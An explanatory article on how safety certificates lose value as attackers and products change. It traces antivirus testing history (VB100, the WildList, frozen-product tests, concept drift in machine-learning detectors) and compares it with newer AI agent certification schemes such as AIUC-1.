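# How safety certifications for AI decay as adversaries adapt

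## What does a safety certificate claim, and how can the claim stop being true?

A safety certificate is a third party's statement that a named version of a product met a stated standard on a stated date. People rely on certificates when they cannot run the tests themselves. A school choosing antivirus software has no malware (software written to do harm, such as viruses) to test it against, and a bank choosing a chatbot may have no staff who know how to attack one. Independent laboratories have tested and certified antivirus products for more than twenty years. Certificates for AI systems are much newer; the scheme described below began in 2025.

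A certificate's literal claim is about a past test (for example, that a laboratory found on 3 February that a product recognised 1,190 of 1,208 malicious files), and that claim stays true. But buyers want to know whether the copy they install will stop the attacks of the coming year, and the certificate becomes weaker evidence of that over time. *Certificate decay* is the growing gap between a product's certified performance and how well it now resists the attacks in use.

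### Antivirus products and AI safeguards

An antivirus product combines several defences. The oldest is the signature, a pattern from a known malicious file, which the product looks for in every file it scans. Signatures are quick and rarely wrong, but a small rewrite of the file can defeat them. Heuristics are looser rules that flag traits common in malware, so they can catch new files, but they make more mistakes. With cloud look-up, the product sends a fingerprint of the file to the vendor's servers, which hold larger and more up-to-date records than the user's machine. Behaviour blocking stops a running program if it does something suspicious, such as encrypting documents one after another. Many products also filter web addresses to keep malicious files from being downloaded.

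A *safeguard* is any part of an AI system meant to stop harmful use. A chatbot's safeguards have to judge language instead of files. Developers first train the language model underneath the chatbot to refuse certain requests. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), which audited four popular chatbots, explains that this training sits in the model's weights (the numbers it learned), belongs to one version of the model, and passes to everything that companies build on it. Companies then add defences around the model, such as standing instructions, filters that screen the user's message and the model's reply, and limits on what the model can do with other software. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets the system to do what its safeguards should prevent.

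### An antivirus certificate, part by part

Virus Bulletin, a British testing company, certifies Windows security products under the name VB100. Its *VB100 Test Report* (2026) on Coro Endpoint Security, made by Coronet Cyber Security, records an ordinary pass. The testers ran version 2.5.83.1 (3.7.1) on Windows 11 Pro on 3 February 2026. The *test set*, the collection of attacks used to score a product, held 1,208 malicious Windows programs of kinds recently in circulation. Coro recognised all but 18 of them and raised no false alarms on 99,999 legitimate files.

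The pass mark was much lower than that. A product has to recognise at least 75% of the malicious programs and raise false alarms on no more than 0.05% of the legitimate files. Coro could have missed 302 programs and kept its certificate, though it would have lost its A grade.

The test also covers only part of a product's protection. According to Virus Bulletin's *VB100 FAQs*, the testers never run the malicious files and only present them to the product, so the test doesn't exercise behaviour blocking or web filtering. For that reason, Virus Bulletin tells readers not to rank products by their VB100 scores. A product with a C grade and a detection rate of 87% may protect its users as well as one with an A+, because its later layers may stop what the first one missed. The company defends the narrow test by saying that most users encounter common malware, which nearly all products catch at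 this first layer. Vendors take part voluntarily and pay for the test.

According to Virus Bulletin's *VB100 for vendors*, a certificate covers one edition of a product, not the vendor's other editions or another company's product that uses the same detection engine. Tests are quarterly, and the vendor stays certified as long as the product keeps passing. One failure is allowed if the product passes the next test.

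The VB100 logo has kept its name while its pass mark has changed, so someone who remembers an earlier rule will misread the logo under a later one. VB100 once allowed no misses. Version 1.1 of Virus Bulletin's *VB100 methodology* let products miss 0.5% of the malware and wrongly flag 0.01% of the clean files. Coro, with 18 misses, or about 1.5%, would have failed under that rule. This does not mean that products have got worse, since the malware in the test has changed too. In 2008 the test set was based on the WildList, a list of viruses known to be in circulation. Seltzer (2008), in *The Anti-Malware Certification Problem*, thought the list so outdated that VB100 could not help him choose a product.

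### Four measures

Most figures in this field are shares of a count. The first two rows of the table are Virus Bulletin's results for Coro. The last two are invented, and show what the results would be if someone had then run the 18 missed programs and behaviour blocking had stopped 12.

| Measure | What the tester counts | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Malicious files the product recognised before they ran | 1,190 of 1,208 | 98.51% |
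| False alarm rate | Harmless files the product blocked | 0 of 99,999 | 0.000% |
| Protection rate (invented) | Attacks that did no harm, whichever layer stopped them | 1,202 of 1,208 | 99.50% |
| Attack success rate (invented) | Attacks that got through | 6 of 1,208 | 0.50% |

An antivirus product's detection and protection rates differ when a later layer stops malware that earlier layers missed. To measure protection, a laboratory has to stage something close to a real infection. The Real-World Protection Test, run by the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives, imitates a user who browses the web and opens links in email, with every layer of the product switched on. Such tests are expensive, so they use fewer cases than detection tests.

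For a single attempt, the attack success rate is one minus the protection rate, but attackers often get more than one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has roughly a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are rarely independent, but a low success rate per attempt can still mean a high risk over a month.

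Tests should count false alarms separately because a product could reach perfect detection by blocking everything, just as a chatbot could by refusing every question. They also need many clean files. A product with a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would almost certainly raise no false alarms in a test with 100 clean files, which is why Virus Bulletin uses about 100,000. The acceptable number of false alarms is a matter of choice. AV-Comparatives (2026) allows ten in its clean set before it lowers a product's score.

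AI tests borrow these measures, but with an added source of error. A log records whether an antivirus product flagged a file, whereas a person or a program has to judge whether a chatbot's answer was harmful, and must do so thousands of times. *AILuminate* (2025) describes how this is done in a chatbot safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. A written standard defines the hazards and what counts as a violation, and a set of prompts tests the chatbot on them. A group of specially trained language models marks the answers, and people check only a small share of the marks. The benchmark then converts the results into an overall grade and a grade for each hazard.

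### The same parts in an AI certificate

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. Intercom is an early holder, for its customer-service chatbot Fin. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Intercom, Inc* lists the entry as new or renewed on 11 January 2026.

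AIUC-1 has recognisably the same parts as VB100, but they are looser. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser notes that the scheme does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which system the certificate covers. He advises buyers to find out exactly which model versions and tools the auditors examined. Instead of a set of test files, testers use more than a thousand risk scenarios every quarter, according to Intercom. An auditor judges whether the vendor meets more than fifty controls, rather than checking a result against a figure like 75%, and Zeltser warns that paperwork alone can be enough for some controls. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* page, the certificate lasts twelve months, with technical tests at least every three.

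Zeltser is more worried about who pays and who profits. The vendor picks its auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance to the companies that hold it. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders answer that the insurance counters this conflict of interest, because AIUC loses money when a certified agent does damage. This argument is reasonable, but it covers only losses that lead to an insurance claim.

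### Who the anti-malware testers are

Three laboratories recur in the history of anti-malware testing, and all receive money from vendors, though in different ways. Virus Bulletin tests only products whose vendors sign up and pay. To stop vendors from showing only their good results, it publishes every test that began as a public one and keeps private tests private, except in rare cases when it judges the data unsound.

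AV-TEST, in Magdeburg, Germany, chooses which products to test, picking the best-known and most widely used. According to its *Certified Security* page, Windows products can earn up to six points each for protection, speed and usability (mostly based on false alarms), and need at least ten of the eighteen points for a seal. Full marks for speed and usability already total twelve, so the seal alone is weak evidence about protection. AV-TEST says vendors can use the certificate in their marketing for twelve months after the test ends.

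AV-Comparatives usually chooses 15 to 20 well-known products for its main public series, based on market share, readers' requests and its own capacity. Entry is free, but vendors can pay for feedback and for the right to use the logo. It also receives public subsidies. On its *Fee structure* page, AV-Comparatives says that the fees, which began in 2008, have no influence on results and that all major testers charge for such services.

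The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both vendors and laboratories, publishes rules for how vendors and laboratories should deal with each other. The rules let a vendor become a formal participant in a test, with certain guaranteed rights, but not all vendors do. AMTSO's *AV-Test Windows Consumer Test Series 2026* (2026) lists four vendors that became participants and twelve that did not but whose products AV-TEST still included.

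### Three causes of decay

A safety standard for kettles might require that the handle stays cool and that the heater switches off when the water has boiled away. A kettle that passes in January should pass in December if the factory keeps making it the same way. Even this certificate can mislead, because the manufacturer might cheat or switch to a cheaper thermostat, but the way water boils does not change in response to the standard.

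The most obvious cause of decay is that malware writers change their programs to evade detection. Virus Bulletin notes that they can repackage the same malware into a million different forms. A certified product then gives less protection, even if the product and its certificate are unchanged. People who attack AI systems can likewise revise an attack after seeing how the safeguard responds. The research group FAR.AI allowed for this in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, writing that the strongest results in its tests were "not a certificate of safety", because they showed only that the models had held against the attacks the group ran.

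Products change as well. Antivirus vendors must constantly send out updates, so the product a customer runs is almost never exactly the one in the report. The updates usually improve the product, but the certificate is not evidence that they do. An update to an AI product can replace the model it runs on. In March 2026, about ten weeks after the date on its certificate, Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* reported that nearly all of Fin's English chat and email conversations now ran on a new model, Apex 1.0, instead of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0. The announcement does not mention a retest. Apex may be the safer model (Intercom says it makes fewer things up), and a quarterly test should have covered it within about three months. Until then, the earlier tests were evidence about a system built on a different model.

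In its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) recommends reassessment when the model version, standing instructions, guardrails or tools change, and also when the threats change. Some changes happen without a new release. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) points out that an agent's stored memory can fill with outdated assumptions, or a tool it depends on can start to work differently, so a claim made at release can go out of date even though the system never failed a test.

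The remaining cause is that companies get to know the test they have to pass. VB100 vendors get at least ten days' notice and an invitation to send a new build. Afterwards they receive the fingerprints of the files they missed and can ask for samples, and they can buy private tests that follow the same procedure. This lets vendors catch the laboratory's mistakes, and users gain when a vendor updates its product to stop malware it had missed. But a vendor can also add signatures for those particular files without improving anything else. Virus Bulletin limits the benefit of doing this by changing the malware from test to test. AI certification has a similar arrangement. Schellman, the first accredited auditor for AIUC-1, writes in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that AIUC's own team helps the client find and close gaps before AIUC runs the technical tests. MLCommons (2026) plans to offer developers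 practice tests as well as official ones.

Different tests detect these causes. Running new attacks on the certified version shows how far attackers have advanced, while repeating the original attacks after an update shows whether the update broke something. Neither test will reveal much about a vendor that prepared specifically for the certification test, because its score may have been too high when the certificate was issued. Detecting that requires attacks the vendor has had no chance to prepare for.

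## How did the test sets behind anti-malware certificates go stale?

For much of its history, VB100 took its malware from the WildList, which other people compiled. The list recorded which viruses were infecting users' computers, or were "in the wild". Zwienenberg (2013) dates the list to 1993, when the antivirus researcher Joe Wells began asking colleagues which viruses they were seeing. Wells suspected that only a small share of the thousands of known viruses caused any infections. Testers liked the idea because they saw little merit in catching a virus that existed only in researchers' collections.

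According to the notes in *The WildList* (1995), the list showed only which viruses someone had found in the wild and was not a list of "currently common" viruses. But certifiers came to depend on it. The notes to the WildList Organization's *The WildList* (2010) name Virus Bulletin, ICSA and Secure Computing as certifiers that used it.

### From an infected computer to a certificate

A virus reached the VB100 test in five steps:

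1. A volunteer reporter, usually someone at an antivirus company, received a sample of the virus from a user and sent it to the WildList Organization.
2. If a second reporter also sent it in, the virus went into the main part of the list. Viruses with only one reporter went into a second part, which certifiers ignored.
3. The organisation published the list each month and shared samples of the viruses in the main part with antivirus companies.
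4. Virus Bulletin announced which edition it would use and made fresh copies of the viruses from the organisation's originals.
5. Testers scanned the copies with each product. Under Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Procedures*, a product earned the award if it detected all of them and raised no false alarms on clean files.

Vendors therefore had the viruses before the test. Harley and Lee, who worked for two antivirus vendors, list this among the standard objections to WildList testing, along with slow sample validation and the narrow range of malware.

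### What the volunteers missed

Vesselin Bontchev, who himself reported to the WildList for the Icelandic vendor FRISK, published a long critique of it in 1999, *The WildList—Still Useful?* His best evidence came from a virus called Groov. Each time Groov copied itself on a Windows 98 machine, it uploaded a small file to FRISK's server, which gave the company an accidental count of infections. Bontchev wrote that the uploads implied tens of thousands of infected machines. In the same period FRISK received two reports of Groov with a sample attached, the only kind the WildList accepted. Groov made the list anyway, and one of the organisation's directors thought this settled the matter. Bontchev replied that a virus with only thousands of infections might produce no usable report.

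The reports were also skewed because users mostly contacted a vendor when its product had trouble with a virus. The antivirus developer Alan Solomon once released a version of his product that could no longer remove Cascade, a virus that seemed to have died out. He then received many reports of Cascade. It had been circulating all along, but users hadn't told the vendor while products were removing it.

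Old entries were hard to remove from the list because the organisation asked reporters which viruses they had *not* seen in the past eight months, and hardly anyone could remember. In 2008 Seltzer complained in eWeek that the April list still included a Windows 95 virus from 2000. Age alone doesn't make an entry useless, though. Old email worms such as Netsky were still arriving in large numbers in 2007 because owners had never cleaned their infected computers.

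### Thirteen additions a month

By 2007 the number of malicious files was growing much faster than the WildList. *The WildList is Dead, Long Live the WildList!* (Marx and Dessmann, 2007) reviewed every edition since October 1995 and found an average of 13 additions a month. AV-TEST, where Marx and Dessmann worked, was receiving about 225,000 new malicious files a month from its own sources.

| Date | New malicious files reaching AV-TEST per month | Average monthly additions to the WildList that year |
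|---|---|---|
| End of 2004 | about 10,000 | 21 |
| End of 2006 | about 100,000 | 26 |
| Mid-2007 | about 225,000 | 20 (January to May) |

The two columns count different things, since many of the files are repackaged copies of the same malware and reach few or no victims. Marx and Dessmann thought it would have been reasonable for the WildList to add between 100 and 1,000 entries a month. That is at least five times the actual rate, though they did not expect the list to add 225,000.

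The figure was low partly because few people were reporting. The May 2007 edition listed 84 reporters, of whom 11 had sent anything in, compared with nine of 33 in October 1995. Reporting was tedious because volunteers had to wait for a form and return it quickly. Nobody could stand in for a reporter who was ill or on holiday.

The rule that two people must report a virus also became harder to satisfy. In November 2001, 23 of the 32 active reporters sent in the same new worm, BadTrans. In the first five months of 2007, no new entry had more than four reporters. Attackers had moved from worldwide outbreaks to smaller campaigns, such as fake invoices emailed to German speakers every few days. Such a campaign could do a lot of damage in one country without two volunteer reporters noticing it.

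### Why the list left out trojans

A virus copies itself into other files, and a worm copies itself from computer to computer. A trojan horse doesn't copy itself, so criminals have to distribute it, often disguised as something useful. The WildList accepted viruses, worms and some self-spreading bots (programs that let an attacker control a computer remotely), but no trojans.

This restriction dated from the list's origin as a list of viruses, and even Bontchev, who wanted to change much else, wanted to keep it. It was practical because a tester could confirm that a sample was a working virus by getting it to copy itself. Virus Bulletin left out listed viruses that it could not replicate.

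But by 2007 most malware writers were after money, which they could make from a trojan that stole banking passwords, whereas a worm mainly caused damage. A product could still earn a VB100 award that year without recognising any banking trojans. Marx and Dessmann cite figures from the vendor Panda Software, which classed 83% of the new malware it found in the first half of 2007 as trojans and 8% as worms. They also found that, in Microsoft's rankings for that July, only one of the ten threats its products blocked most often on users' computers was eligible for the WildList, as were three of the ten its removal tool most often found already installed. Marx and Dessmann distrusted such rankings because vendors seldom explained how they had counted, but these all suggested that most threats were ineligible for the WildList.

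### Five months old on the day of the test

The list was also late. The May 2007 edition came out about 40 days after the month ended, so a virus reported on 1 May was about 70 days old by then. Many testers used a list that was three months old, to give vendors time to add detection for everything on it, so some samples were five months old before anyone tested a product on them. Vendors were already updating their products every few hours.

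A user in early June wanted to know whether a product would stop the malware that had spread in May. Because of the delay, the test instead measured whether the vendor had dealt with that malware by the autumn, when it already had the samples. Marx and Dessmann suggested testing products as they stood at the end of the month, without later updates. They also wanted the list to cover every kind of malware, have an independent owner, and be published weekly or even daily, using automatically collected samples.

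### Who gained from an easy list?

Marx and Dessmann suspected that some people had reasons to leave the list as it was, though they called this "pure speculation". Only 10 to 15% of the reporters were independent of antivirus companies. A vendor that reported a virus its own product missed would help put that virus into a test the product might then fail.

Bontchev had described a case that fits it. A virus called ColdApe emailed a taunt to the editor of *Virus Bulletin* every time it copied itself, so the editor knew of hundreds of infected sites. After nearly 15 weeks, no other reporter had submitted the virus, although many of the victims were customers of two large vendors that had their own reporters. Bontchev took this as a sign that some vendors avoided reporting viruses they could not yet detect. This evidence is weak, because Groov had also gone almost unreported, and Bontchev himself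 was the reporter in that case.

The other suspicion was that the list's owner, which also sold certificates, had a financial reason to keep the list easy, because more products would pass and it could sell more certificates. Marx and Dessmann presented this as basic economics and gave no example of anyone acting on it. They also had an interest in the matter, because their own laboratory, AV-TEST, was a rival.

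### The defence of a minimum standard

In May 2007, antivirus researchers and testers met in Reykjavik to discuss how to improve testing. Abrams (2007), in *AV industry comments on anti-malware testing*, reports that almost everyone there agreed that the WildList no longer measured how well a product protected its users. Myles Jordan of Microsoft said the industry had kept using the list because the tests were easy to pass. John Hawes, who ran the VB100 tests, asked why some products failed in every round if the tests were easy.

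The two claims are compatible because most products scored close to 100%, but a single error was enough to lose the award. eWeek described a McAfee product whose detection Hawes had called "dependably excellent" until it got one sample wrong.

A year later the vendor Trend Micro announced that it would withdraw from VB100. Its technical chief for anti-malware, Raimund Genes, objected in The Register's *Trend withdraws from 'irrelevant' VB100 anti-virus test* that Virus Bulletin tested products offline and only on their ability to match known patterns. He added that vendors kept old signatures in their products just to pass, which slowed them down. Trend Micro had done badly in recent rounds, but Genes denied that this was why it was withdrawing. Marx told the same reporter that the April 2008 list held 678 samples, fewer than AV-TEST then received in an average hour.

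Hawes (2008), in *A commitment to quality and reliability*, answered that VB100 measured whether a vendor was competent and reliable, and that Virus Bulletin had never claimed it showed a product could detect all malware. Vendors already shared samples with one another, so nothing on the list should have been new to them, and their laboratories were far larger than Virus Bulletin's. One pass or failure meant little, so readers should look for a steady record of passes. Hawes thought this kind of check was becoming more important as more suspect programs were sold as security software.

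This is a good defence of the test. It even helps Hawes's purpose that vendors have seen the samples, because a vendor that misses malware it has had for months was probably careless. Bontchev had reached much the same view in 1999, that failing ruled a product out and passing made it worth considering and "nothing more".

The defence that the certificate was only a minimum standard is weaker given how buyers saw it. Vendors printed the logo on their boxes, and Bontchev complained that buyers took it as a mark of superior quality. A minimum standard also has to be updated as the requirements for basic competence change. In 1995, catching the viruses in circulation was a fair test of basic competence. By 2008, basic competence surely included catching trojans, and a VB100 pass gave no direct evidence of that.

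### Wider and faster lists

The WildList Organization eventually widened its list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Virus WildList gets a significant makeover and extension* described an Extended WildList that accepted malware whether or not it copied itself. The security company Cyren welcomed the change, saying that less than 1% of the malware it received could copy itself.

Virus Bulletin made the extended list part of the award in late 2011 and, for the first time, let products use cloud look-up in the test. Vendors had protested loudly about the new list, but only two of nearly 60 products missed the award solely because of it, according to Hawes (2011), in *VB100 Comparative review on Windows 7 Professional*. The extended list was broader but not much fresher. The test used the August lists with a deadline in October, which gave vendors time to prepare.

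The same review included a test on malware from the previous seven days, which did not count towards the award. Most products did somewhat worse on the newest files. Agnitum's product, for example, detected everything on both WildLists but a smaller share of the samples from the last few days.

AMTSO, the industry's standards body, launched a faster source, the Real Time Threat List, in 2013. Vendors, testers and academics would share samples, malicious web addresses and data on where each threat was appearing through it. AMTSO hoped that testers would use the data to give common threats more weight and design tests for particular regions. The list has since grown, and AMTSO reports more than 75,000 new samples a month.

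Under version 1.0 of Virus Bulletin's methodology, testers took an average of 1,200 to 1,300 fresh samples a day from the new feed for a supplementary test that did not count towards the award. The award still depended on detecting everything on the WildList, which Virus Bulletin called "extremely well-vetted".

There was probably a good reason for keeping the slower list. If a vendor loses its award over one miss, every file in the test has to be malware beyond dispute, and checking takes time. Once a few misses are allowed, a doubtful file does less harm, and a laboratory can use newer samples that it has checked less thoroughly. The rules allowed misses first and changed the samples later. Version 1.1, the first to allow any misses (12 to 16 samples, by Virus Bulletin's estimate), still used the WildList. Version 1.3 replaced the list with 1,000 to 2,000 malicious programs that had recently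 been in circulation.

The WildList's last owner, Verizon, closed the list. AMTSO said the closure had left a gap in the industry, and set up a successor called ThreatList, whose terms are in the *ThreatList License Agreement* (2023). AMTSO invited the old WildList reporters to join. After trials in 2024 and 2025, it halted the project and planned to move ThreatList's main features into the Real Time Threat List.

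### What VB100 tests today

VB100 now runs under version 1.7 of its methodology. Virus Bulletin chooses the malware mainly from threats it has recently encountered itself. The selection includes common and less common families, some newer and some older. Vendors no longer receive the test set in advance. Since version 1.3, Virus Bulletin has reserved the right to postpone a test until it has a new set if fixing a technical fault would reveal samples to the vendor. That version also ended a product's certified status 180 days after its last pass.

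These changes address most of Bontchev, Marx and Dessmann's complaints. The samples are recent and include trojans, and they can be added without waiting for two volunteers to fill in a form. Genes's complaint still partly applies because the test leaves out behaviour blocking.

Fresh samples also make scores harder to compare. Abrams expected the WildList to "evolve or die", but he credited it with making tests repeatable, because different laboratories could run the same viruses and compare results. Emsisoft, a vendor, reports that its product detected 97.80% of 1,640 malicious programs in the VB100 test of March 2026. It reports a detection rate of 99.29% for the June test. The product may have improved, or the June malware may have been easier to recognise, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which.

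## How fast does protection fall when attackers change and the product does not?

A laboratory can separate changes in a product from changes in the malware by holding one constant. In a *frozen-product test*, which laboratories call a retrospective test, testers stop a product's updates on a chosen date and then test it only against malware that appeared later. AV-Comparatives used to run one twice a year as a follow-up to its main detection test, according to Virus Bulletin's *AV-Comparatives releases latest retrospective figures* (2009).

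Hardly anyone uses antivirus software without updates, but the test was meant to measure how well a product recognised malware its vendor had not yet analysed. This matters in the hours or days before an update arrives.

### Eight days without updates

AV-Comparatives froze 15 antivirus products as of 16 August 2010 and used them to scan malware that first appeared between 17 and 24 August. Detection rates ranged from 37% for PC Tools to 62% for G DATA, with an average of 54%, according to AV-Comparatives' *Proactive/retrospective test* (2010). The test set contained 23,237 samples of malware that was widespread at the time, according to the web edition, *Retrospective / Proactive Test August 2010* (2010).

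With updates, these products recognised nearly everything. AV-Comparatives' *Summary Report 2010* (2010) gives the leading products' average scores over the ordinary detection tests of February and August. AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test February 2010* (2010) gives the February scores, so the August scores can be calculated to within rounding. For example, G DATA scored 99.6% in February and averaged 99.7%, so it must have scored about 99.8% in August. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test May 2010* (2010) reports the results of a frozen-product test it also ran in February, with 20 products and 27,271 samples from the eight days after the freeze.

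| Product | February, updated | February, frozen | August, updated | August, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G DATA | 99.6% | 61% | about 99.8% | 62% |
| Avira | 99.3% | 53% | about 99.7% | 59% |
| F-Secure | 97.8% | 52% | about 99.0% | 56% |
| Bitdefender | 97.5% | 50% | about 99.1% | 54% |
| Symantec | 98.6% | 43% | about 98.6% | 51% |
| PC Tools | 98.7% | 17% | about 98.1% | 37% |

Signatures for files a vendor already has do little against the next week's malware. In August, G DATA and PC Tools were less than two points apart with updates and 25 points apart without them. Microsoft's product scored 96.3% in the ordinary February test, slightly below PC Tools, but without updates it detected 59% of the new malware, against 17% for PC Tools.

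The 54% detection rate applies only to malware that AV-Comparatives chose because nobody seemed to have seen it before the freeze. A user that week would also have met plenty of older malware, which a frozen product could still recognise, so the figures don't show that overall detection fell from 99% to 54% in eight days. "New" was also a loose term, because when AV-Comparatives checked the vendors' records in February, it found that some vendors had seen certain files months or years before others had.

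The frozen products were also offline, while the ordinary February test had allowed them to use the internet. AV-Comparatives also published offline scores on the February test set for three products, so the two effects can be roughly separated. McAfee's product fell from 98.9% to 94.9% offline and then to 38% on the newer malware, which therefore accounted for most of its loss. Most of Panda's loss came from the missing connection, as its score fell from 99.2% to 73.3% offline and then to 63% on the newer malware.

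All these figures are detection rates from scans alone, as in VB100, so a complete product would have protected its user better than 54% suggests. AV-Comparatives told readers not to be alarmed by low percentages. A product could earn its top award by detecting half the new malware and raising few false alarms, as Symantec's did with 51%.

### The vendors that stayed out

AVG, Kingsoft, McAfee, Norman and Trend Micro chose to be left out of the August results. AV-Comparatives said one reason for such refusals was that some vendors thought a test without a live connection misrepresented what their products could do. This was a fair complaint for a product like Trend Micro's, which had lost 22 points in February just from going offline.

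But these five products had also done badly in February, when they detected between 11% and 38% of the new malware and all ranked in the bottom eight of the 20. The average frozen score rose from 43% in February to 54% in August, but the 15 products that stayed had already averaged 49% in February, so about half of the apparent improvement came from the weaker products leaving.

### What the live connection adds

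Vendors have since moved more of their detection to their own servers. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2025) shows how much 19 consumer products depended on those servers in September 2025. The testers scanned 9,995 malicious files with each product, first offline and then online. They then ran any files the scans had missed, still online, and counted a failure if the product did not prevent or reverse all the changes the malware made.

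| Product | Detected offline | Detected online | Protection rate, online | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.99% | 7 |
| Microsoft | 88.4% | 97.9% | 100% | 27 |
| McAfee | 87.3% | 99.3% | 100% | 46 |
| Quick Heal | 75.6% | 93.2% | 99.48% | 23 |
| Panda | 67.6% | 95.4% | 99.85% | 85 |
| Average of all 19 | 93.1% | 98.0% | 99.92% | 23 |

On average, a product missed about 690 files offline and 200 online, and failed to protect the computer from eight. The offline average looks better than it should because several products share an engine. For example, G Data, Total Defense and VIPRE use Bitdefender's, which barely needs an internet connection. If each engine counts once, the average offline detection rate is about 90%.

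The offline column shows how much each product's detection depends on the vendor's servers. It does not show what happens when a product stops receiving updates, because these products had their latest ones. Panda's detection of more than a quarter of the test set depended on the servers. A certificate for such a product partly covers a service that the vendor can change or switch off without changing the version named on the certificate.

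A vendor's cloud service can also fail. In AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test August 2011* (2011), Sophos and Webroot, which used Sophos's technology, scored lower because of trouble with their cloud systems during the test. AV-Comparatives added an estimate of what the cloud would have detected and listed both products out of competition. Users would have been less protected during such a fault and may not notice it, since a computer can be online while the vendor's service is unreachable. AV-Comparatives suggests that vendors of products that rely heavily on the cloud should warn users when the connection fails.

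It is harder to say how much protection a user would lose, because AV-Comparatives ran the missed files only with the connection on and so has no offline protection rate. Behaviour blocking might stop many of the files that Panda's offline scan missed. Offline scanning can also raise more false alarms because the product cannot check a suspicious file against the vendor's list of harmless ones.

A live service slows certificate decay. A vendor can classify a new file on its servers and protect every connected customer almost at once. AV-Comparatives adds that keeping part of the detection on the servers makes it harder for malware writers to adapt quickly to new rules. If the rules were on their own computers, malware writers could study them at leisure.

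The 99.92% average is for malware that was at least a month old. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples at the beginning of August and ran the test at the beginning of September, so the vendors had weeks to analyse the files. The 2010 test covered malware so new that the vendor had had no time to analyse it. Most attacks that users encounter fall between these two in age, and tests that take fresh attacks from live websites come closer to what users face.

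### Detectors that learn from examples

Eight days are too few to show a trend, but research on machine-learning malware detectors covers several years. Developers train these detectors on many apps already labelled harmless or malicious. The detector learns which features are associated with malware, such as the permissions an app requests or the system functions it calls. What it has learned stays fixed until someone retrains it, so an old detector is in effect a product that has not changed.

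*Concept drift* is a change in the incoming data that makes a trained model out of date. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) explains that a feature that marked malware in the training data may stop marking it a month later, while the detector still relies on it.

For years, many researchers tested detectors in a way that hid this problem. They mixed apps from the whole study period, divided them at random into ten parts, trained the detector on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. A detector could train on apps from 2016 before being tested on apps from 2014, which is impossible in real use. Malware also comes in families of closely related programs. A random split puts at least one member of nearly every family into the training data, so the test rarely includes families the detector hasn't trained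 on, even though new ones keep appearing in real use.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this had inflated results. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and tested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines the detection rate *r* with precision *p*, the share of flagged apps that really are malicious:

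F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

The detectors DREBIN and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83 with random splits. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

An unrealistically high share of malware in the test could hide the decline almost completely. The original MaMaDroid paper reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 in a setting where 86% of the apps were malicious. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware in both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 with random splits and 0.96 with the apps in date order. A detector that flagged every app in that mix would score 0.95, because nine in ten of its alarms would be right.

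### One number for a falling score

A detector's score in its first month tells a buyer little about its second year. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore proposed the *area under time*, which *DRMD* (2025) writes out as follows. If *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the scores in *N* successive periods (so that *n* = *N*), the area under time is the average of the midpoints between neighbouring scores:

AUT = [(*P*₁ + *P*₂)/2 + (*P*₂ + *P*₃)/2 + … + (*P*ₙ₋₁ + *P*ₙ)/2] / (*N* − 1)

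Suppose a detector scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in four successive months. The midpoints between successive scores are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, and their average is 0.75. On a graph, this average is the area under the line joining the scores, divided by the length of time the line covers.

Researchers now use the measure to rank detectors. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition in which detectors were trained on apps from 2017 to 2019 and then run on four test sets from 2020 to 2022. The detector with the highest area under time won. To rank high, a detector has to hold up over the whole period, but the measure does not show whether its performance is rising or falling. A detector that scored 0.75 every month would tie with the one in the example, although by the fourth month it would be a much better choice.

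### Why measured rates of decay differ

Recent studies report very different rates of decline. In *Moirae* (2026), a detector trained on Android apps from 2011 to 2016 classified 92.46% of apps from 2017 correctly, but only 61.50% of those from 2021. *AsmRAG* (2026) found a much slower decline in a detector called EMBER, whose F1 score fell from 0.948 on programs from the summer of 2023 to 0.905 on programs from the second half of 2024.

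Both papers use these detectors as baselines for a new one that declines less. The system in *Moirae* uses AI agents to run each app and judge what it does, without any training on the older samples. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% in all five years, but its detection rate still fell to about 77% in 2021 because some malware did nothing suspicious while the agents ran it. The AI models behind the agents may also have learned about this malware from material published later, which would be another form of the future knowledge that Pendlebury and colleagues warned about.

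Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers collect their malware. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two collections of Android apps, APIGraph and Transcendent. Both cover 2014 to 2018 and follow the rules about date order and the share of malware, but all five detectors tested did better on APIGraph.

The two collections defined malware differently. APIGraph required 15 antivirus engines to flag an app and Transcendent required four, and malware that more engines agree on may be easier to detect. New malware families also steadily replaced old ones in Transcendent, while APIGraph showed no clear trend. Chow and colleagues add that a single split into training and test periods can happen to fall at a favourable moment, which they call temporal luck. Of the published collections they surveyed, 95% broke at least three of their recommendations.

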